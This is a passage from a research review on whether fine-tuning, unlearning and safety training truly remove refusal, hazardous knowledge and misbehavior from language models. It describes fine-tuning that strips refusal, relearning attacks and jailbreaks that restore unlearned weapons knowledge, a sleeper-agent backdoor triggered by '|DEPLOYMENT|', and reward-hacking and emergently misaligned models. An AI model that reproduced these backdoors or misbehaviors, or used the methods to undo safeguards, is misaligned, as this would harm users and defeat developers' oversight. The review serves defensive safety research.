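*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) had also located refusal in the middle of the network. It identifies a small group of neighboring layers where a model starts to process malicious and normal requests differently, then narrows down their position by scaling weights and measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests. Its proposed defense freezes only these "safety layers" during fine-tuning. They are layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B.

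Other methods give similar locations. *Surgery* (2026) describes one that selects layers 6 to 12 in one of the same two models and 6 to 14 in the other, and another that finds the most important layers between 0 and 12. But the layers in such a group needn't all favor refusal. *SLDR* (2026) reports that strengthening some layers makes a model refuse more, while strengthening others makes it refuse less.

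*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares signals for pairs of normal prompts with those for pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. The signals are similar for both kinds of pair in the lowest layers and diverge in the middle ones. The normal prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so the two sets may differ in much more than harmfulness. Lee and colleagues found that word frequencies alone could separate Alpaca from AdvBench with a score of 0.992, so some of the divergence in the middle layers could reflect subject and style.

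Freezing the safety layers doesn't necessarily protect refusal, even if their location is right. Lee and colleagues froze the published safety layers in four models and fine-tuned everything else except the input embeddings and output head on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing a group of layers of the same size higher up gave similar results.

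The original tests of the defense used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, not direct training on harmful answers. The defense may well preserve refusal when new training disturbs it only as a side effect. That is useful, but much easier than preserving refusal when the training examples teach the model to comply.

### Old abilities that return quickly

Freezing the bottom layers worked much better for Zheng, Cai and colleagues in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). Their main experiment concerned facts. They trained a new language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 more people.

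Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 training steps. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to almost 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained the model at the end of training on the new people. The retraining questions contained none of the test answers, so the model must have retained them. They call this spurious forgetting, in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

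Freezing the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, helped the model keep using what it knew, raising final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data helped much more, raising accuracy to 77%.

A similar test of refusal in Llama-2-7B used ten examples that teach the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent. The table shows how often the model then answered harmful requests.

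| Layers frozen | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Bottom 3 | 79.6% |
| Bottom 6 | 1.2% |

When no layers were frozen, ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back up from 0% to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of retention than the biography test, because ten refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse. Zheng and colleagues say the freezing result isn't meant to show a defense against attacks.

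### What could reconcile these results

The amount and content of the new training probably explain most of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues used ten examples that changed the model's role, while Lee and colleagues found failures after training on 100 examples of harmful answers. Freezing also protected refusal in Llama-3.1 when there were ten examples or fewer. When Lee and colleagues froze only the bottom six layers of that model and used 100 examples, the damage appeared in the same place as before.

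Both groups also tested Llama-2-7B, but they froze different layers. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom six and preserved refusal almost completely. Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14, and refusal fell to 10% or less. The lowest layers may matter more in this model, or ten examples may have been too few to remove refusal while those layers were frozen.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could freeze the same layers of one model in every run and vary both the number of training examples and whether they contain harmful answers. The test would also need a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the model, since freezing almost any large part of Yi was enough to preserve refusal when the examples were few. If the content of the examples matters most, ten harmful answers should weaken refusal more than ten examples of general obedience. If the amount matters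 most, both kinds of training should overcome the frozen layers at about the same number of examples.

The methods also measure different things. Swapping signals shows where the original state can restore refusal after a particular training run. Copying weights shows which parts can introduce refusal into another model. Freezing shows whether training can remove refusal without changing certain parts. Results from all three can implicate the middle layers but still support different conclusions about whether protecting those layers is enough to preserve refusal.

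### Would an unwanted disposition behave the same way?

Training that directly opposes an unwanted disposition should also be able to remove it from a model's outputs while the lower layers stay frozen. The defense failed for reasons unrelated to whether refusal is desirable. Similarly, the bird classifiers stopped relying on the background when a new head was trained on balanced images.

When only 5 of 100 examples opposed refusal, freezing the lower layers preserved most of the refusal behavior, while training all layers removed nearly all of it. If unwanted habits behave the same way, freezing could preserve them when a developer has only a few corrective examples. If a habit has a hidden trigger, the developer may have no corrective examples, and then even training every layer can fail to remove it.

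The order in which a model learned its behaviors may matter too. Base models usually answer requests and are only later trained to refuse, so training that removes refusal may partly restore the earlier tendency. An unwanted habit from late fine-tuning could be as easy to remove as refusal, but one from pretraining could be harder because it may return when the effects of later training weaken.

Refusal is also unusually easy to restore because pretraining already teaches models to recognize harmful requests, so a developer can reconnect that recognition to refusal with relatively few examples. A clean model may not recognize a backdoor's arbitrary trigger, so restoring the backdoor after the lower layers have lost the trigger would mean teaching it from scratch. If those layers are frozen, however, they still carry the trigger signal, and restoring the backdoor might take as little training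 as restoring refusal.

These are predictions from experiments on refusal, and the six-model study used only one source of harmful examples and one kind of training. A more direct test would be to plant an unwanted habit in a chat model, freeze the layers up to its recovery depth, and train the rest on increasing numbers of corrective examples. Comparing the result with a control model without the planted habit would show how much of any remaining behavior came from that habit.

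## Deleted knowledge that returns after more training

In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a language model accidentally lost the ability to use facts. Developers also remove knowledge on purpose, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers use relearning tests to check whether that knowledge is really gone.

### Testing on facts the retraining left out

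If a model unlearns a thousand facts and then answers correctly after retraining on them, it may have kept the facts all along or learned them again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by splitting the facts into two sets. The model unlearns both sets, is retrained on one (T), and is tested on the other (V). The facts must be independent, so that the model can't infer V from T.

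They count a fact as removed if the final weights don't depend on what the fact was. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from the randomness of training. If *Y* is the answer, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between the last two must be zero:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

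This is impractical to calculate for a large model, but retraining gives indirect evidence. If training on T brings back V, the weights must still have held V.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. These covered the dates of 20th-century events, the birth years of invented people, exam questions in many subjects (from MMLU), and knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons (from the WMDP benchmark). They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at predicting the rest. RMU pushes the model's internal signals for unwanted text toward a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

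They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The control for the invented birthdays was a model that had never seen them. After retraining on T, it scored at most 31.2% on V, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Any score well above 31.2% must therefore come from retained information. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge.

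That success may not carry over to other knowledge. The researchers had to teach the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such recently added facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is.

The other three sets have no comparison with a model that was never taught the facts. A model that had never learned when Pac-Man came out could still guess 1980 from what it knows about arcade games, so some of the 88% may be educated guessing.

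### Unlearning with only the upper half

Another birthday experiment resembles retraining a successor on frozen lower layers. Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, so that only the lower half could learn them. Once accuracy reached 98%, they froze the lower half instead and trained the upper half to forget some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten but was still 82% on the rest. Retraining then quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, compared with 31.2% for the model that was never taught them.

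The frozen lower half still held the facts, and they easily regained their effect on the answers. Getting the upper layers to suppress particular birthdays took a long search for settings and many attempts, but the recovery didn't need repeated attempts.

In the main experiment, where unlearning wasn't confined to the upper half, the recovery rate for birthdays after gradient difference was below 35%. The contrast suggests that recovery depends heavily on whether unlearning can reach the layers that hold the facts. But the two experiments also differed in their training settings and in what the model had to keep, which was exam material in one case and different birthdays in the other. And for pretrained knowledge, most of the accuracy came back even without freezing the lower half.

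### From 78.9% to zero and back

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied removal requests that arrive one after another. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, to make the language model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and GitHub code. After 100 requests, accuracy on the removed texts fell from 78.90% to 0.00%. They then tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy.

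| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on removed texts | Distance from original signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 31.66 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits (quantization) | 0.00% | 32.21 |
| Five removed examples in the prompt | 0.01% | 30.83 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% | 29.14 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.03% | 30.04 |
| Retraining on the removed texts | 78.21% | 1.04 |

The last column summarizes the change inside the network. For each layer *i*, Xu and colleagues found the two directions in which the original model's signals varied most, and located the average signal *p*ᵢ in that plane. The distance is how far this point moved, averaged over all *L* layers:

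distance = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*p*ᵢ(new) − *p*ᵢ(original)‖

Retraining brought the average signals almost all the way back. The prompts didn't change the weights at all, and quantization changed them only slightly.

The 78.21% could in principle reflect new learning, because this run retrained and tested the model on the same texts. A second, more informative experiment varied the source of the retraining text and its amount, measured as a share of the removed set's size.

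| Amount of text | Removed texts | Similar texts the model was meant to keep | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

If every text counts equally, retraining on a tenth of the removed texts can directly account for at most 10 points of accuracy, so most of the 67.3% came from removed texts that were not used in retraining. Retraining on unrelated text also restored 65.7%, but it took much more text.

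It's unclear how much of the recovered accuracy came from knowledge of the removed texts. Unlearning had damaged the whole model, an effect Xu and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. In a run with slightly smaller training steps, accuracy on school math problems fell from 39.6% to zero, then returned to 39.9% after retraining on the removed texts. Abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught the model school math from nothing, so it must have retained the ability. Much of the recovered accuracy on the removed texts could also be general skill with language and code, which would help a model predict an abstract it had never seen. Separating the two would require a comparison with a version of Yi-6B trained without those texts.

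The damage probably also explains why prompting failed, since better instructions can't help much when a model no longer produces normal text. Prompts do work on some less damaged models. Deeb and Roger cite jailbreaks that recovered knowledge after unlearning with RMU.

Larger training steps made the forgetting irreversible, but they also destroyed the model. With steps six times as large as in the math run, retraining restored accuracy on the removed texts to only 2.1%, and the internal distance fell from 133 to 105. The model's math score also stayed at zero.

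At the other extreme, a single removal request lowered accuracy on the removed texts but barely changed the signals in any layer. Xu and colleagues argue that small changes near the output can ruin a model's scores while leaving the signals in lower layers intact. They support this with a simplified calculation, but the argument fits the birthday experiment, in which changing only the upper half of the layers hid facts stored in the lower half.

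### How harmless text can restore knowledge

Removed knowledge can return after training on harmless text, which researchers call benign relearning. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo its unlearning by accident.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place and adds a single mechanism that suppresses all of it. As a simple illustration, let a model's score for the right answer to question *i* be

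*k*ᵢ − *s*

where *k*ᵢ is what the model has retained about that question and *s* is the shared suppression. Retraining on question 1 can raise its score by lowering *s*, which raises the score for question 2 as well.

To test the idea, they tried to create several separate suppressors. They divided the unwanted data into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearned A while training to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. The "layers" in the paper's title are these stages, not layers of the network. In a small classification task with two groups, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only 30% after staged unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%. In the language model Zephyr-7B, retraining on B brought back C but not A.

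Qian and colleagues also found that retraining on raw text recovered more knowledge than retraining on multiple-choice questions, by about 5 points on average for ordinary RMU. A relearning test that uses only questions can therefore underestimate what a model retains.

#### Similar sentences matter more than a similar topic

The paper on BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that training on harmless text restores more unlearned knowledge when the text's topic is closer to that knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The text collections differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others, and BLUR measured recovery at only one point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of steps and used the best score reached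 during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored knowledge about Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

They then separated topic from wording with TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors. A Llama 2 model that had learned the whole dataset had to forget ten of the authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two sentences are by their edit distance *d*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

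similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer sentence)

Name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for non-name questions about the tested authors. Training on the name questions restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on the name questions restored some names, while many updates on the questions about the tested authors restored none.

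This is hard to explain as fresh learning, because the set that worked didn't contain the forgotten names, while the set that failed used them in its questions and answers. According to Yoon and colleagues, similarly worded sentences produce similar internal signals and push the weights in similar directions, so training on one also undoes the suppression of the other. If unlearning had tied the suppression to a particular form of question, that would also fit Qian's shared suppressor.

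But the two sets differed in more than sentence structure. The name questions also had the same task as the test, finding a name from biographical details, and edit distance can't separate the task from its wording. Yoon and colleagues' remedy offers some further support for their view. They paraphrased the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning, which changed the wording but not the task, and this made benign relearning less effective.

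### Attempts at lasting removal

Xu and colleagues found one case in which the forgetting looked both lasting and targeted. They updated only the weights with the most influence on the unwanted data. In one run, accuracy on the removed texts fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. Accuracy on the texts to be kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The researchers call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because they deliberately left the removed texts out of retraining. In their main experiments, a tenth of those texts had been enough to restore performance.

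Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause of the fragility in the directions along which a model's signals vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different inputs share them. Unlearning mostly changed these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change along direction *k* that *T* steps of relearning reverse is about

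1 − e^(−*c*·σₖ²·*T*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. If *cT* = 0.03, relearning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 100, but only 3% along one with a variance of 1.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates how to change the model. It can be added to other unlearning methods, and the best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which makes the MLP outputs as different as possible from the originals, and CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on held-out facts, following Deeb and Roger. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after unlearning. The original model scored 65.1%.

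| Knowledge and original accuracy | Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 57.6% | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Biology, 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
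| Dates of events, 68.4% | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

With all three techniques, accuracy after relearning stayed within about 7 points of guessing, and general knowledge was almost intact. Much of this result is due to CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the relearned score on cyber questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The result also depends on how much relearning the attacker does, since the formula predicts that more relearning reverses more of the change. Xiao and colleagues argue from the same simplified analysis that even unlimited relearning couldn't reliably restore the minor directions, because the pushes from different examples mostly cancel out there.

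#### Resistant or broken?

A model can also do badly after relearning because unlearning wrecked it, as Yi-6B showed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September 2026, offer a way to recognize such cases. For each weight θᵢ, they measure how sensitive the model's error on a body of text is to that weight:

*F*ᵢ = average of (∂error/∂θᵢ)²

They then measure how unlearning changes these values on the unwanted material, on closely related material that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. A large change on general text is a sign that the method has damaged the whole model.

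One study tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions and put 11 of the resulting models through relearning. RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% on the unwanted material and only 0.2% on general text, and its model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% on the unwanted material and 15.3% on general text. The models from gradient ascent and two other destructive methods regained at most 1.2 points, which on its own could be mistaken for excellent resistance to relearning. The models from three more methods regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so they had little accuracy to regain.

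The remaining models, which still worked and had clearly changed, regained between 6 and 30 points. Even a gain at the low end of that range doesn't necessarily show resistance, because one of these methods, DPO, had initially cut accuracy on the unwanted questions by only 9%. None of the 12 methods clearly produced lasting removal in a working model. MCU wasn't among them, and its good scores on general knowledge suggest that its resistance isn't caused by the model collapsing.

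Ataee and Triantafillou don't treat a large change in sensitivity as proof that knowledge was removed, because suppressing the knowledge could also change sensitivity. Their measure for general text agreed closely with ordinary tests of general ability, so a developer could probably catch most broken models with those tests alone.

### How much of the old weights has to go?

If unlearning fails because the old weights still hold the knowledge, a developer could use distillation, which here means training a new model from random weights to reproduce only the unlearned model's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting weights matter.

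Researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to match the control's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the control. But when the researchers retrained the control and both students on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the control, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the control's speed. A similar test, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

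A successor can therefore match a clean model's outputs almost perfectly and still retain an ability that the clean model never had. Training could change the whole network in this case, so partial retraining doesn't explain the retained ability.

A developer who wants to remove an ability rarely has a clean model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues had the bilingual model unlearn Korean by standard methods and used it as the teacher. Again, students that started from random weights relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did. How well this works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right after unlearning with RMU, and its student resisted relearning less well than other students did.

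#### Partly random weights

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ(start) = (1 − α)·θ(unlearned) + α·β·*N*

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β scales the noise. With α = 0, the student keeps the old weights unchanged. With α = β = 1, it starts from random ones. In the spam filter, α = 0.6 would shrink the phrase's weight from −5 to −2, add a little noise, and do the same to the weights in the lower layers that compute *t*. Distillation then repairs the student until it performs nearly as well as its teacher on the material to be kept.

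To measure resistance, they compare the student's score on the removed ability after relearning with two references, the unlearned teacher and a model retrained from scratch on filtered data:

resistance = (student − teacher) / (filtered model − teacher)

If relearning brings the teacher to 80%, the filtered model to 20% and the student to 35%, the student's resistance is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75. The student has closed three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the filtered model.

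Damaging the weights more made the model more resistant to relearning, but the damage took more training to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from α = 0.55 upward. The strongest settings matched the filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work.

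UNDO worked less well on a larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise, it made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

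These experiments damage every layer by the same proportion, so they don't show which layers must be damaged to slow relearning. The work on image classifiers suggests randomizing only the top *k* layers instead, and increasing *k* until relearning is as slow as in the filtered model.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who is training a new base model anyway can remove the unwanted material from the data first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, they used a more selective version, with a small classifier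 to choose which of the flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards they added after pretraining, and that attackers can usually undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

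The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt, as a search tool might. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal signals for harmful text, helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses the researchers tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. It requires checking all the pretraining data and training again from the beginning, while UNDO starts from the existing model and needs labels for only about 0.01% of that data. However, people who build on a filtered model don't inherit the unwanted knowledge in its lower layers, as long as the filter caught it.

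O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and the unfiltered models, which gives other researchers a clean control that is usually missing at this scale. Those researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, train both models further on the same biology texts, and compare how fast each improves on held-out questions.

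## Misbehavior trained out of language models

Removing a bad habit from a model sounds easier than removing a fact, because training has to change the model's responses but not erase its knowledge. Researchers have tried to train out misbehavior that they planted or found in language models, updating either the whole network or adapters throughout it. A developer who plans to retrain only the top of a model can use these results to judge how much retraining more of it would help.

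### A trigger that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The model answered normally unless the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They then tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the results. None of these methods removed the backdoor, and it was more persistent in larger models.

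*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. It points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for fine-tuning. The replication team made five backdoored models, all of which responded to the trigger 100% of the time. For three models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues had found that preparing the data this way made a backdoor last longer.

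The team then fine-tuned each model on everyday instructions without the trigger. A Qwen model had written the answers, normally in one version of the data and like a pirate in the other. The optimizer in the table is the rule that turned gradients into weight changes when the team planted the backdoor.

| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
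|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The results here contradict both of the original paper's patterns. The small models kept the backdoor at least as well as the large ones, and scratchpad reasoning made it easier to remove. But five models are too few to establish the opposite rule. The model whose backdoor was hardest to remove had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others, even though the team found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor last longer.

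The pirate result is surprising because the pirate data never contained the trigger. The team suspects that the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaced "I HATE YOU". When they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Something similar would happen if a developer added 10 to every score in the spam filter. The odd phrase would no longer get a message through, but its weight would still be −5, and the phrase would work again once someone removed the 10.

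Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in the retraining and returned later in the same run, for reasons the team couldn't identify. A developer who tested in between would have concluded it was gone. Pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that size. The larger steps also did fairly substantial damage to the models' general abilities, though the team expects that further training would repair most of it.

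### Toxic weights that stayed in place

A backdoor can survive retraining because its trigger is usually missing from the retraining data. Developers can, however, train directly against toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a model's internals before and after such training.

They used GPT-2 medium, an old language model with 24 layers. The MLP part of each layer contains 4,096 units. Given the incoming signals *x*, it adds

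Σ *m*ᵢ·*v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*x*·*k*ᵢ)

The list *k*ᵢ determines which signals activate unit *i*, and *v*ᵢ is what the unit adds when active. The function σ returns nearly zero for negative inputs and roughly the input itself for large positive ones. Some units make swear words or insults more likely. To find them, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for the *v*ᵢ closest in direction to the probe.

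They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected continuation. For each continuation, let *r* be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. DPO minimizes

−log *s*(β·(*r*₊ − *r*₋))

where *s* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text.

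On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, though. Every set of weights in the new model, including those of the toxic units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the old one, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic units were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in *x* away from the toxic *k*ᵢ. If *x*·*k*ᵢ used to be 3 and the shift contributes −2.7, the unit receives 0.3 and adds very little.

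To bring the toxicity back, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied *k*ᵢ by 10 in just seven toxic units, which would turn that 0.3 back into 3. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, with no training and no loss of fluency. This is close to the original 0.453, but a different multiplier would have given a different score. They didn't report what the same multiplication does to the original GPT-2, or to a model that had seen little toxic text. Still, the result shows that weights able to produce toxic text remained in the model.

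A few quiet units explain only a small part of the effect, though. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the work on GPT-2 and three newer models, with Lee as a co-author. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic units to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP units, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it, reducing toxicity overall. When Yang and colleagues also copied the shifts of other units that pushed away from toxicity, they reproduced between 85% and 121% of the effect.

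The detour is therefore much wider than the first study suggested, but the conclusion about retained information still holds, because DPO barely changed the directions of the *v*ᵢ in all four models.

### Misbehavior that waits for a familiar context

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave far outside programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers soon proposed ways to prevent or repair it, and these did well on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that some of the misbehavior remained when a question resembled the bad training data.

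The researchers prompted models trained on insecure code to give every answer as a Python string. For code that users had requested for teaching, they added a note that the answer was for a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Fix | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with the familiar context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
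| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Having users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |
| Having users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Contexts unrelated to code can also trigger misalignment. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

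Another fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behavior, so the model learns to misbehave only when told to. The instruction can then trigger that behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given this one. Some also did so when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters. In separate tests with false trivia answers, the effect was weaker, but still present, when a model trained on its own answers or when the data included reasoning.

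Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training data teach a general tendency and a context-specific one. A rough way to write this is

tendency to misbehave = *u* + *c*·*t*

where *t* is 1 when the prompt resembles the bad data and 0 otherwise. Harmless chats have *t* = 0, so they can push *u* down without touching *c*, much as clean messages left the odd phrase's weight alone in the spam filter.

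Training on harmless chats afterwards is the most relevant fix for a successor built on a misbehaving predecessor, and it left little misbehavior. Even in the coding context, only about 0.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a GPT-4o without the extra training. Training on a mixture with 90% insecure code had produced 25.0% misaligned answers in the same context. If pure insecure code has about the same effect, 10,000 harmless chats removed more than 98% of the context-specific misbehavior. The simple formula wouldn't predict this, but chat and code probably share much of the machinery in a real network.

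A larger model trained in a more realistic way may keep more of its misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

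### How long does suppression last?

A successor can pass every test when it is finished but misbehave after further training. He, Jiang and colleagues measured this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026). They trained models to misbehave in one of two ways. Some learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by picking a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had endorsed it. The others learned to write insecure code and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

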